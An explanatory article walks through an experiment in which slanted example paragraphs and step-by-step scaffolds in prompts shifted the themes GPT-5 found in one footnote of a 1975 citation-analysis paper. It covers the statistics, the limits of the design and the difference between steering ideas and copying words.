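# How slanted prompts steer a language model's interpretation of scholarly texts

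## What a prompt nudge is, and why one citation can be read in several ways

A large language model is an AI system, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that produces text in response to a prompt. The prompt includes the user's request and any documents, instructions and examples supplied with it. Researchers use these models to summarise papers, weigh evidence, find sources and interpret difficult passages. A prompt sets the task, but it can also steer the model towards some answers over others, often without the person who wrote it noticing. Suppose two scholars give the same model the same three articles and ask what purpose one footnote serves. One adds a sentence about how citations can quietly correct other people's work, and the other adds a sentence about how citations point students to introductory reading. These additions may lead the model to interpret the footnote differently.

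### Nudges, instructions and scaffolds

The sentence that each scholar added is a *nudge*, meaning text in a prompt that favours some interpretations without ordering the model to adopt them. In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5 with a nudge that opens with the idea that "a neutral reference can mask a corrective undertone". The model can accept this and still find no corrective undertone in the passage it is given. An *explicit instruction*, such as "Explain how this footnote criticises the authors it cites", tells the model to find criticism, so a model that does so has only done what the user asked.

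A *scaffold* prescribes intermediate work, such as "Check whether the cited article credits Price, quote the passage, and only then interpret the footnote." It may well be more neutral than a nudge, but someone still had to decide which checks to require. A model that has just written a paragraph on whether the article credits Price has that paragraph in its context when it interprets the footnote.

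A nudge can affect the output in two ways. Say that 10 out of 100 interpretations written without a nudge treat a footnote as a claim about who had an idea first. If the scholar adds a nudge about how citations can rewrite an idea's "genealogy" and the number rises to 20, that is *steering*, a change, caused by the prompt, in how often the model produces certain ideas, emphases or conclusions. If the number stays at 10 but those ten interpretations use the word "genealogy" where they used to have "history", that is *copying*, the reuse of the prompt's own words or examples, whether or not the ideas change. The two can easily happen together, and they are easy to confuse when skimming because a borrowed word makes an old idea look new.

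Scholars cannot easily leave the slant out of a prompt. In *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025) describe how a generative model can take on an unfamiliar task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Examples are therefore an ordinary way to show a model what one wants, but any set of them leaves some possibilities out. Simons says that examples can make the output more specific but can also supply ready-made storylines and vocabulary.

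### What a reference does in its passage

To see how a slanted prompt affects interpretation, one needs a text that supports several readings, preferably one that people have already argued over. Simons took his text from citation context analysis, which studies the function of a reference in the passage where it appears.

The field exists because citation counts are crude. A paper that supplied the key equation for someone's research gets one citation, and so does a paper that the same author mentions only to call it wrong. Simons traces the attempt to do better to two articles in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1975, one by Moravcsik and Murugesan and one by Chubin and Moitra. It has kept people busy since: Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies of citations in scientific documents from the years 2006 to 2018 alone. Chubin and Moitra's contribution was a scheme of six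 categories, each excluding the others:

- Essential, basic: the findings depend on the cited paper.
- Essential, subsidiary: the research needs a method, tool or mathematical result from the cited paper, though this has no direct connection with its subject.
- Supplementary, additional information: the cited paper contains an independent supporting observation with which the citing author agrees.
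- Supplementary, perfunctory: the author mentions the paper as related and makes no further comment.
- Negational, partial: the author suggests that the paper is partly wrong and offers a correction.
- Negational, total: the author calls the paper completely wrong and offers an alternative.

Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 41% of the references in thirty articles on theoretical high energy physics as perfunctory. Chubin and Moitra, using their own scheme and sample of high energy physics, got 20%. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but it is large for a task that sounds as simple as counting the references that contribute nothing to an article.

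The older question behind these labels is why scientists cite at all. Cozzens (1981), in *Taking the Measure of Science*, compared the main answers. For Norman Kaplan, writing in 1965, a reference acknowledges an intellectual debt. Scientists who publish an idea risk having someone else claim it, and an informal agreement to name the source protects everybody. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that authors use references to help persuade readers that a result is new, important and true, since readers cannot see this for themselves. Authors may even cite respected papers "in order to shine in their reflected glory". Cozzens reasonably objected that most references go to papers that are not especially respected or widely cited, so citing them would lend an author little prestige.

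The wording of a reference can matter whether Kaplan or Gilbert is right. If citing acknowledges a debt, failing to cite is an offence, and scientists treat it as one. Cozzens found a dispute over credit in opiate receptor research in which colleagues wrote to the aggrieved party, acknowledging the achievement, to repair relations. But such complaints seldom appear openly in print. Scientific American's *Your theory is rubbish (but I won't say it out loud)* gives one practical reason, which is that a journal may send a manuscript for review to the people it criticises, so authors who want to get published tone the criticism down. An analyst who looks only for open disagreement will therefore miss some of what is there, though looking for hidden disagreement may lead the analyst to find it everywhere.

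### Footnote 6

In the first of two sentences in their article's sixth footnote, Chubin and Moitra credit Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, with introducing a distinction between "references" and "citations" in a 1970 book chapter. (When one paper cites another, the link is a reference for the citing paper and a citation for the cited one.) They say the distinction was "then reiterated" in Gilbert and Woolgar's *Essay Review* (1974), a sixteen-page article on the quantitative study of science. The second sentence reads: "We relax that distinction until the findings of our analyses are reported."

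This looks like housekeeping. Two sources get their due, and the authors announce that they will use two words loosely for a while.

Gilbert analyzed the footnote in his 1977 article on persuasion. The footnote cites Gilbert himself, so he had inside knowledge of one of the texts and a personal interest in the matter. Simons reconstructs Gilbert's argument as a series of steps.

Gilbert first looks for the right category in Chubin and Moitra's scheme. Both "perfunctory" and "additional information" would fit, but neither seems to him self-evidently appropriate. This is already a slight problem for the scheme, because its categories are meant to exclude each other.

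He then turns to the word "reiterated", which suggests that Gilbert and Woolgar merely repeated what Price had said. If so, citing Price would have been enough. Chubin and Moitra may have added the second reference to be thorough, or for some other reason.

The next step requires information that isn't in the footnote. The 1974 article draws the distinction but doesn't cite Price at the point where it defines the terms. A reader who knows only the footnote would probably assume that it does, since people who reiterate something usually say where they got it.

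Gilbert now puts the omission next to the phrasing. Price "introduced" and the other two "reiterated". Chubin and Moitra have thereby supplied, in public, the credit that the 1974 article left out. So their sentence, he concludes, could "be read as an implied admonishment" for failing to give Price his due. And if it is an admonishment, the reference may belong among the negational ones, at the far end of the scheme from where he started. (Even then the fit is loose. Chubin and Moitra define negational references by error and correction, and poor manners about credit are not quite an error.)

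The omission is real, and somewhat worse than the footnote alone suggests. By Simons's comparison of the texts, the 1974 article echoes Price's language and notation almost word for word. But a little further on, the article cites the same chapter by Price for his "Price's Index" and related points, which people trying to hide their reliance on Price would not usually do. The omission could be meaningful, or it could be a small lapse by authors who were otherwise generous with credit.

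Simons thinks the text supports the rebuke well but sees several other plausible interpretations. "Introduced, then reiterated" can be read as plain history, or as moving the credit back to Price without intending a reproach. A reader who starts from the second sentence may decide that credit is not the issue, and that Chubin and Moitra name both sources mainly to show that they know the rule they are about to bend.

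### Why there is no answer key

Chubin and Moitra had doubts about settling this by asking the authors, since people who explain their own reasons for citing may give self-serving answers. Gilbert did not claim to know what the authors had intended. He argued that classification only works if competent readers share an understanding of what a reference means, and that they often will not, especially if they lack inside knowledge of the texts and quarrels involved. An author may also have left the meaning vague on purpose.

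Readers do sometimes agree about citations. Henry Small, whose work Cozzens also reviewed, examined the sentences in which later authors referred to a set of very highly cited chemistry papers, and found that they described a paper in the same words 87% of the time. But Small measured agreement on what a famous paper stands for, which is much easier to reach than agreement on why an author mentions it. Even when most readers agree on what a paper stands for, their reading can differ from what its author meant. Cozzens noticed that most people who cited Kaplan's article used it as a critique of citation analysis, while Gilbert's unusual description of it was probably closer to what Kaplan would have considered his main point.

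Some interpretations are still better than others. Whether the 1974 article credits Price at the definition is a matter of fact, and a model can get it wrong. But nobody has the correct answer to whether Chubin and Moitra are criticizing the article for leaving him out. Simons and colleagues consider this normal in the history, philosophy and sociology of science, where meaning depends on context and is often ambiguous. They want language models to support interpretation in these fields without replacing it.

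Researchers usually test a prompt by running the model on questions with known answers, changing the prompt, and checking whether accuracy falls. Footnote 6 has no known answer to score against, so if a nudge doubles the number of interpretations that mention a rebuke, the model has become neither more nor less accurate. Researchers can instead collect many interpretations under each prompt, record which ideas each one contains, and compare how often those ideas appear.

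### Steering as a shift from a baseline

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt steerability as the degree to which prompting can move a model's steered profile away from its base profile. A profile is the distribution of scores that a model's outputs receive on some set of measures. The base profile comes from the model without any steering, and the steered profile comes from the same model after a change to the prompt.

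Their own application was personality. They asked models yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, then put statements of principle into the prompt and asked again. To compare models, they computed an index for each direction of steering:

index = (distance from base profile to the extreme − distance from steered profile to the extreme) ÷ distance between the two extremes

The "extreme" is the profile of a model that gives every answer in the desired direction. Suppose the index measures a single idea that an interpretation either contains or lacks. If the idea appears in 10% of interpretations at baseline and 20% after a nudge, the distance to "always" shrinks from 90 points to 80. The extremes are 100 points apart, so the index is 0.1, which matches the ten-percentage-point increase in the idea's frequency. The index is negative when a prompt shifts the answers in the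 opposite direction from the one intended.

A baseline is whatever interpretation the model produces without the nudge, not a neutral one. Miehling and colleagues stress that baselines differ a lot between models. The baseline also limits what a nudge can do, since an idea that already appears in 95% of interpretations can gain at most five percentage points.

Finding the baseline also takes more than one run, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model generates text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Simons gave GPT-5 the text of footnote 6 thirty times with an identical prompt and asked for a category from Chubin and Moitra's scheme. For the reference to Gilbert and Woolgar, the model chose "perfunctory" in 19 runs and "additional information" in 11.

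If those proportions are accurate, two runs of the same prompt will disagree about 46% of the time. A scholar who tries a prompt once with a nudge and once without, and gets two different labels, has therefore learned almost nothing about the nudge. Thirty runs are better, but the usual statistical margin still puts the true share of "perfunctory" somewhere between roughly 45% and 80%, a range wide enough to hide a shift of ten points.

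The amount of variation also depends on how finely one sorts the answers. "Perfunctory" and "additional information" are both supplementary categories, and all thirty answers fell into that broader group. Given that consistent baseline, even one "negational" answer under a nudge would have been worth examining.

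## An experiment on one footnote: how example paragraphs shifted GPT-5's themes

GPT-5 classifies footnote 6 as supplementary every time, so Chubin and Moitra's categories are too coarse to show what a nudge does to its reading. Simons started from that classification in an experiment published in February 2026. He gave the model the full articles, had it look for less obvious interpretations, and changed the prompt to see which ideas became more common.

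### From the footnote to the full articles

In the first stage, GPT-5 saw only the footnote. It chose a category and noted what it expected to find in the cited works. In 29 of 30 runs it predicted, with little hedging, that Gilbert and Woolgar would cite Price. Of the notes, 27 use "expected to", two use "likely to", and none uses "may". The prediction fails at the definition, so Simons could later have the model check it against the article.

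In the second stage, GPT-5 received its surface classification again, along with PDFs of Chubin and Moitra's article and the two cited works. Simons told it to act as a sociologist of science and return five readings per run, each consisting of one interpretation and the model's justification for it. Each reading had to contradict or complicate the surface classification, rest on evidence in the texts, and take a different angle from the other four.

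He wrote two versions of this prompt. The *1-step* version goes straight to the five readings. The *4-step* version is a scaffold:

1. Check the first-stage expectations against the cited works, with quotations or page references and no guessing about motives.
2. Pick out up to five words or phrases in the footnote that could carry a further meaning.
3. Examine the rest of Chubin and Moitra's article, including where the footnote comes, whether the same sources return, which other sources appear beside them, and what the footnote does for the argument.
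4. Propose the five readings, using what came out of the earlier steps.

GPT-5 did all of this in a single response. Its intermediate notes may offer clues to how it reached a reading, but Simons warns against treating them as a record of its reasoning. Only the 4-step version of the prompt gave GPT-5 the first-stage expectations, so if the two versions produce different themes, the cause could be the steps or this extra information.

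Simons paired each version with a nudge he called *Toward*, with one he called *Away*, and with no nudge, making six prompts. He ran each prompt 15 times, for 90 runs and 450 readings, or 75 readings per prompt. Every run used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the same settings. The whole experiment cost about $6.24 in model fees.

Even without a nudge, the prompt assumes that citations are strategic and often mean more than they appear to, and it rules out the plain reading. The no-nudge condition therefore shows how often an idea appears when the prompt already tells GPT-5 to be suspicious, and the experiment measures how a paragraph of examples changes that frequency.

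### The two nudges

Both nudges are short paragraphs with five examples of what a citation might be doing. The examples are general and don't name any of the authors involved.

The Toward paragraph describes moves that a suspicious reader could plausibly find in footnote 6. Authors may use a neutral-sounding reference to correct someone who missed a predecessor. They can change who appears to have originated an idea by giving some earlier works more prominence than others. They may mention a critic to set the criticism aside, or point to others who took the same methodological shortcut so that their own looks respectable. Citing people on both sides of a divide may also win over readers from rival camps.

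The Away paragraph also describes things scholars do, but they fit footnote 6 less well. The footnote has two sources and no praise, so most of these take some effort to apply. The paragraph covers praise so lavish that it amounts to mockery, superfluous references that please a collaborator, loosely related sources piled up to borrow their authority, long reference lists meant to make the author look widely read, and references included mainly for students who need an introduction.

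### Sorting 450 readings into 21 themes

In one reading, generated by GPT-5 under the 4-step prompt with the Toward nudge, the words "introduced" and "reiterated" present Price as the founder and Gilbert and Woolgar as his intellectual descendants, which hides how critical they were of work like his. Simons found four themes in this reading: stressing Price's priority, downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar, presenting the distinction as settled consensus, and heading off criticism.

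He had first tried to give each reading a single theme, but gave up because so many readings combined several. He then reread the outputs until he had 21 *theme codes*, yes-or-no labels for whether a reading contains a given idea. A reading can have any number of them. His totals add up to 887 labels, about two per reading.

In 208 of the 450 readings, GPT-5 interprets the footnote as a licence to use the two terms loosely for a while, by far the most common theme. Heading off criticism appears in 106, downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar in 73, and bridging separate intellectual camps in 68. The rarest themes are that the footnote serves teaching, with eight readings, and that it downplays Price, with five. With so few cases spread over six prompts, one or two readings can make a rare theme look responsive to a nudge.

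### One effect worked by hand

For each theme, Simons fitted a *linear probability model*, which estimates how the chance of finding the theme in a reading depends on the prompt:

Y = β₀ + β₁·Scaffold + β₂·Toward + β₃·Away + β₄·(Scaffold × Toward) + β₅·(Scaffold × Away) + ε

Y is 1 if the reading contains the theme and 0 otherwise. Scaffold is 1 for the 4-step prompt and 0 for the 1-step prompt. Toward and Away are each 1 if the prompt includes that nudge and 0 otherwise.

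The theme of downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar makes a good example. It appeared this many times in each set of 75 readings:

| | Toward | Away | No nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-step | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 1-step | 15 | 11 | 12 |

The terms of the equation follow directly from these counts:

- β₀ is the theme's frequency under the 1-step prompt with no nudge, 12 out of 75 or 16.0%.
- β₁ is the effect of the scaffold when there is no nudge. The count goes from 12 to 8, a change of −5.3 percentage points.
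- β₂ is the effect of Toward under the 1-step prompt. The count goes from 12 to 15, or +4.0 points.
- β₃ is the effect of Away under the 1-step prompt, from 12 to 11, or −1.3 points.
- β₄ records how much more Toward does when the scaffold is present. It adds ten readings under the 4-step prompt and three under the 1-step prompt, and the difference of seven readings is +9.3 points.
- β₅ is the same comparison for Away, which adds one reading under the 4-step prompt and removes one under the 1-step prompt, for +2.7 points.
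- ε is the remainder for an individual reading, which either contains the theme or doesn't, whatever its probability was.

The *average marginal effect* of Toward is its effect averaged over the two prompt versions. Toward adds 13.3 points under the 4-step prompt and 4.0 under the 1-step prompt, so the average is 8.7, which Simons rounds to +9. Pooling the counts gives the same difference, 33 out of 150 against 20 out of 150.

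The regression has six coefficients for six prompts, so it reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Simple division would have given the same frequencies, and Simons needs the regression mainly to estimate the uncertainty around them. He chose a linear model over the more usual logistic one because its coefficients are already in percentage points.

A single run of the prompt returns five readings. On average, 1.1 of them downplay Gilbert and Woolgar with the Toward nudge, and 0.7 without it. The nudge appears to work better with the scaffold (+13) than without it (+4), but with 75 readings per prompt, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

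### Which themes moved

The table below pools the two prompt versions, so every count is out of 150 readings. The last three columns are differences in percentage points, calculated from the counts.

| Theme: the footnote is... | Toward | Away | No nudge | Toward minus none | Away minus none | Toward minus Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar | 33 | 20 | 20 | +8.7 | 0.0 | +8.7 |
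| Bridging intellectual camps | 27 | 23 | 18 | +6.0 | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| Stressing Price's priority | 12 | 9 | 4 | +5.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Presenting the distinction as consensus | 15 | 3 | 9 | +4.0 | −4.0 | +8.0 |
| Appealing to the journal's reviewers | 4 | 18 | 5 | −0.7 | +8.7 | −9.3 |
| Teaching newcomers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.0 | +5.3 | −5.3 |
| Licensing loose use of the terms | 69 | 63 | 76 | −4.7 | −8.7 | +4.0 |
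| Turning the distinction into an empirical question | 13 | 12 | 20 | −4.7 | −5.3 | +0.7 |
| Challenging the general discussion of the distinction | 0 | 5 | 5 | −3.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

(For the consensus theme under the 4-step prompt with Toward, Simons prints 10 readings and 10%. Ten out of 75 is 13%, and the count must be the correct figure, since the six counts for this theme add up to its total of 27.)

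The Toward nudge mostly had the effect its wording suggests. It mentions muted critics, revised ancestry and rival audiences, and GPT-5 wrote more about all three. These ideas also appeared without the nudge, so it made existing readings more frequent. The Away nudge had no net effect on the downplaying theme, which appeared in 20 readings both with and without it.

Teaching is the one theme that appears only when the prompt suggests it. One of the eight readings describes the footnote as a signpost pointing readers who are new to the terminology to the standard definitions. Simons considers this reading strained, because nothing else in the article suggests that its authors had beginners in mind. The example shows a risk of irrelevant hints, since GPT-5 found a way to use this one and even found some textual support for it.

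Away also produced more readings in which Chubin and Moitra are trying to please the reviewers of *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that published their article, though none of its examples mentions journals. Simons suggests that the paragraph's emphasis on the social side of citing may have shifted GPT-5's readings toward the journal and its readers, and away from the practical side of using two words loosely. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The example about borrowed authority had very little effect. Readings in which Chubin and Moitra borrow Gilbert and Woolgar's authority rose from 10 to 11, and readings in which they borrow Price's rose from 3 to 6.

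Changing the scaffold from the 1-step to the 4-step prompt moved the themes about as much as the nudges did. Across 225 readings with each prompt, the consensus theme rose from 7 readings to 20 and the theme of borrowing Gilbert and Woolgar's authority rose from 10 to 23, or about 6 percentage points each. The theme of licensing loose usage fell from 114 to 94 (9 points), and the theme of projecting a pragmatic, empirical attitude fell from 27 to 12 (7 points).

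Readings under the 4-step prompt were also much shorter, averaging 388 characters against 607 under the 1-step prompt, perhaps because GPT-5 had already put its quotations into the earlier steps. The shorter readings still contained about as many theme labels in total (445 against 442), but the mixture of themes was different. Simons attributes this difference to the steps, which make the model isolate phrases and compare sources, and so encourage it to treat the phrasing as significant. Researchers who add a list of checks to make a prompt more rigorous should expect it to change the conclusions too.

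### How much could be chance

The experiment has 63 effects to test: three average effects (Toward, Away and the scaffold) for each of 21 themes. Even if the prompts made no difference, about three of these would look significant at the usual 5% level. Simons singles out twelve, so the prompts very probably did something, but we can't tell from the count which of the twelve are flukes. He corrected for multiple testing when he analysed vocabulary but reports no such correction for the themes.

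His paper also includes a joint test of whether each theme's frequency differs anywhere among the six prompts. The twelve effects concern eleven themes, because two of the effects are on the loose-usage theme. The joint test found differences for six themes: consensus, downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar, challenging the general discussion, pragmatism, the journal and teaching. It found none for priority, bridging, loose usage, the empirical question or Gilbert and Woolgar's authority. Simons points out that such a broad test can miss real effects, so failing it does not show that an effect is zero. It is still a reason to trust the effects on those five themes less.

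The sizes are also uncertain. Treating the 300 readings with Toward or no nudge as independent gives a 95% interval of just above zero to about 17 points around the +8.7 for downplaying. The interval for bridging is roughly −2 to +14, which includes zero.

The readings are not independent, however, because each run produced five of them together. Simons therefore grouped them by run when estimating uncertainty, and describes this as the more conservative choice. It usually is, because items in the same group tend to resemble each other. Here the prompt required the five readings to differ, so a run that has already produced one reading about bridging is less likely to produce another. If no run contained more than one, then 27 of the 30 Toward runs mentioned bridging, compared with 18 of the 30 runs without a nudge, and the interval narrows to between +2 and +10 points. Grouping by run is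 correct either way, but it can narrow the interval as well as widen it, and each of these figures is based on only 30 runs.

The evidence is strongest for the teaching theme. If the nudges had no influence on it, each of the eight teaching readings would have had a one-in-three chance of falling under Away, and the chance of all eight doing so would be (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600. That is too unlikely to be explained by the number of themes Simons examined, and the direction was predictable from the nudge. Challenges to the general discussion dropped from five readings to none under Toward, but this is much weaker evidence, since five coin tosses all come out the same way one time in sixteen.

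Simons also mentions some differences between individual prompts. For example, readings in which Chubin and Moitra side with Price's research programme appear 8 times out of 75 under 4-step with Toward and once under 1-step with Away. But the six prompts form 15 pairs, which makes 315 possible comparisons over the 21 themes, so some large gaps are bound to appear by chance. He presents at least one of these differences as only suggestive, and that seems right for all of them.

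### The missing neutral paragraph

A larger problem is that the nudged prompts lean in a particular direction and also contain five examples, while the prompts with no nudge contain none. Perhaps any paragraph about citation would have changed the mixture of themes, whatever its slant.

This worry matters in practice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model then gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence of gender bias. In separate tests on medical triage, editing the prompt had a larger effect than run-to-run variation with the original prompt in 14 of 24 cases. Only two of those 14 edits also had a larger effect than a paraphrase of similar extent.

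Simons's no-nudge runs are more like the repeated runs than the paraphrase, so by this standard they are too weak a baseline. The size of the edit also matters. Yang and colleagues found that answers to two of their three triage questions changed more often as they reworded more of the prompt, and a nudge adds a whole paragraph.

Still, the objection is stronger against some kinds of result than others. The percentages for the medical questions count any change of answer, whereas Simons's main effects have a direction, which usually matches the content of the nudge. General sensitivity to wording would not lead GPT-5 to write about newcomers only when the prompt mentions students.

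Putting examples in a prompt can narrow a language model's output, and the content of those examples can steer it, as Fortier, Chen and West (2026) showed in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They worked with base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. When they asked one of these to complete a metaphor about time, it compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put three stock metaphors about life, love and anger before the request, it mostly chose a river or a thief, although neither appeared in the examples. When they replaced the stock metaphors with ones about nature, the models' metaphors on their five topics shifted towards things like mist, seeds and fog.

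Simons's data allow a partial correction. Toward and Away each contain five examples, so comparing them keeps the presence of examples constant. The last column of the table above makes this comparison, and it divides the themes fairly clearly. Four themes still differ by 5 to 9 points (consensus, the journal, teaching, and downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar), so for these it matters which examples the prompt contains.

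The evidence is weaker for priority and bridging, which rose under both nudges and only 2 or 3 points more under Toward than under Away. Loose usage and the empirical question fell under both nudges. Much of the change in these four themes may come from having a paragraph of examples at all. The total number of theme labels was also higher with examples, at 305 under each nudge and 277 with no nudge. Perhaps examples of any kind lead GPT-5 to include slightly more ideas in a reading, but the difference is small and could be chance.

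The repair is only partial because comparing two slanted paragraphs doesn't show which one caused the difference. Consensus appears 15 times under Toward and 3 times under Away, compared with 9 with no nudge. Toward may have encouraged the idea, Away may have displaced it, or both may have happened.

To settle this, Simons would have needed another paragraph of the same length and form with no bearing on the interpretation. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a task in which models judge whether a text is positive or negative. It replaces the example texts with neutral factual statements and keeps the format and the possible answers the same. For footnote 6, five facts about how journals format their references might work. But even harmless examples can affect a model's later answers. In *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, Cho (2026) tested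 a chatbot that questions physics students and found that a single worked example in its prompt carried over into unrelated conversations, although the students in those tests were scripted.

### One coder and one footnote

Simons coded all 450 readings himself, which he acknowledges as a limitation. He does not report *blinding*, which would have hidden from the coder which prompt produced each reading. Deciding whether a reading "downplays" Gilbert and Woolgar takes judgement, and a coder who knows that the reading came from a prompt about muted critics may be quicker to conclude that it does.

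Researchers have long known about this sort of bias. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, describe an early experiment in which students ran ordinary rats through a maze. Students who believed their rats were bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than those who believed the opposite. Holman and colleagues also compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, with one blind and one nonblind experiment in each pair. The effect was larger in the nonblind experiment in 63% of the pairs, and they estimated that effects were about 27% larger on average without blinding. The margin of error was wide, and blind and nonblind studies may also differ in other ways.

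Nobody knows whether a figure from biology applies to reading footnotes. If it did, the +9 for downplaying would shrink to about +7, so the effect would remain. Inflation of that size could matter more for priority or bridging, where the results were already uncertain.

Blinding would also be harder here than in a laboratory, because the outputs pick up some of the nudge's vocabulary and a coder could often guess which prompt produced a reading. Having a second person code the same readings would help more, because it would show how often two people agree on a theme. With only one coder, even a modest inconsistency could matter, since the 9-point gap for downplaying amounts to 13 readings out of 150.

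The themes are also somewhat circular, because Simons developed them from the same 450 readings he then used to test the prompts. Without the Away nudge, he would have had no teaching readings and so no teaching theme. Deriving themes from the readings is a sensible way to explore unsorted material, but a stricter test would fix the list of themes first and apply it to new runs.

More runs would make these percentages more precise, but only for footnote 6. That footnote presumably allows more interpretations than one that just gives the source of a number, so the same example paragraphs might have less effect elsewhere. The effect might also be larger in a text where GPT-5 has weaker default tendencies. Simons calls the study a proof of concept and says the method needs testing on other citations.

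No one has published a replication on a later model. *Reconstructive citation context analysis using large language models* (Simons, Arnaout and Gurevych, 2026) offers a roadmap for this way of studying citations. The nearest test of slanted prompts on a newer model concerns a different task. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports no clear effect when Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies under a confirmatory or a sceptical instruction. This neither contradicts nor supports Simons's result, since checking a numerical result leaves much less open than interpreting a footnote. Repeating the experiment would take only a few dollars in model fees, so cost can hardly be the obstacle. Most of the work would be reading and coding another 450 interpretations of the same two sentences.

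## Steering and copying: when ideas change and when words reappear

Simons's theme codes record which ideas a reading contains, regardless of GPT-5's wording. He later counted how often words from the two nudges appeared in the same 450 readings. We can compare the theme codes with the word counts to examine whether the example paragraphs changed GPT-5's interpretations or mostly its vocabulary.

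### Four possible outcomes

Take an invented nudge: "Some citations plant a flag, marking out territory that the authors want for their own field." A scholar collects 100 readings of a footnote without this sentence and another 100 with it. In the batch without it, 12 readings contain the idea that the authors are claiming a topic for their field, and 2 use the words "flag" or "territory". The batch with the nudge could come out in four ways:

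| Outcome | Readings with the idea | Readings with the words | A reading one might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 2 | The footnote tells readers which definition the article follows. |
| Copying only | 12 | 25 | With its terms defined, the article can move into the territory of data. |
| Steering only | 30 | 2 | The authors treat the topic as a matter for sociologists and leave librarians out. |
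| Both | 30 | 25 | The footnote plants a flag for sociology. |

A single reading can't show which of these has happened, because the idea and the words both sometimes appear without the nudge. In one reading that Simons prints, from a run without a nudge, the footnote protects Chubin and Moitra against a charge of "conceptual slippage". "Slippage" is also a conspicuous word in the Toward paragraph, so someone comparing the two could easily assume that GPT-5 had copied it from there.

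### Counting the nudge's words

Simons calls the reuse of a nudge's vocabulary *lexical echo* and measures it against outputs produced without that nudge. He drew 78 items from the two paragraphs, leaving out very common words like "the". Some items are stems, so "genealog" matches both "genealogy" and "genealogical". For each reading, he recorded whether each item occurs at least once, then fitted the linear probability model he had used for the themes.

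With 78 items, about four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so Simons corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the items from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The limit for the first item's p-value is 1/78 of 5%, the limit for the second is 2/78 of 5%, and so on. Every item down to the last one that meets its limit counts as a finding. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings should then be false alarms.

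Seven items from the Toward paragraph became more frequent by this standard. The table lists each with the themes closest to the sentence it comes from. All changes are measured between the 150 readings with no nudge and the 150 with Toward.

| Item | Increase in points | Extra readings with the item | Change in the closest themes, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "enrol" | +18.0 | 27 | Bridging intellectual camps: +9 |
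| "genealog" | +13.3 | 20 | Downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar: +13; stressing Price's priority: +8 |
| "slippag" | +12.0 | 18 | Licensing loose use of the terms: −7 |
| "refram" | +9.3 | 14 | Bridging intellectual camps: +9 |
| "audience" | +9.3 | 14 | Bridging intellectual camps: +9 |
| "rival" | +5.3 | 8 | Bridging intellectual camps: +9 |
| "rewrit" | +4.7 | 7 | Downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar: +13; stressing Price's priority: +8 |

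The word "slippage" looks most like a case of copying without steering. The nudge uses it in the example about methodological shortcuts. GPT-5 used the word in 18 more readings, but the nearest theme, that the footnote allows loose use of the two terms, became slightly rarer.

"Enrol" rose three times as much as its theme, bridging camps. At least 27 Toward readings must contain the word, and 27 are about bridging camps, so either all of those contain "enrol" or the word also appears in readings about something else. "Genealogy" and its related ideas rose by similar amounts, which is consistent with both steering and copying.

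The result for the Away paragraph was closer to steering without copying. In the teaching reading that treats the footnote as a signpost, the model calls it "didactic signposting for non-specialist readers". The nudge contains "readers" but not "didactic" or "signposting", and the reading uses none of the nudge's more distinctive words, "students", "introductory" and "survey".

None of the Away paragraph's own vocabulary survived the correction, though "social" and "reader" had each risen by 6.7 points before it. Simons held words to a stricter standard than themes, counting a 5-point drop in one theme as an effect of Away but not a 6.7-point rise in a word. The results therefore don't establish that Away changed GPT-5's ideas but left its words alone. Away's vocabulary was also harder to reuse, since footnote 6 gives a model little reason to write "flattery" or "encyclopedic".

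### Why an echo does not prove copying

Simons is careful to say that these figures are not proof of direct copying. A word can become more frequent simply because the idea it normally expresses has become more frequent:

share of readings with the word = t × w + (1 − t) × v

Here t is the share of readings that contain the idea, w is the share of those readings that use the word, and v is the share of the other readings that use the word. Steering changes t, and copying changes w or v.

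Suppose that only readings about an idea's ancestry use "genealogy", and that half of them do. If a nudge raises the share of readings about ancestry from 10% to 20%, the share using the word rises from 5% to 10%. The same increase occurs if the share about ancestry stays at 10% but all of those readings now use the word. The echo is 5 points in both cases, but only the second involves copying.

One can separate steering from copying by counting how often a word appears among readings that share a theme. Simons did something similar for "reiterated", which comes from the footnote and not from a nudge. About 95% of the readings that downplay Gilbert and Woolgar mention "reiterated", with or without the scaffold. He doesn't report the same breakdown for "genealogy" or "enrol", though he already has the data for it.

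The word markers are also fairly crude. Simons notes that his search for "author" also matches "authority". The printed patterns for "work", "ties" and "own" would likewise match "framework", "communities" and "known". "Down" matches every "downplay", so the results for those two markers overlap. "Social" may be the most misleading, since it matches the name of the journal *Social Studies of Science*. Away produced 13 more readings about that journal and 10 more containing "social", so GPT-5 may just have been naming the journal more often. The markers also miss synonyms. A reading that replaces "genealogy" with "lineage" keeps the nudge's idea and perhaps its imagery, but doesn't count as an echo.

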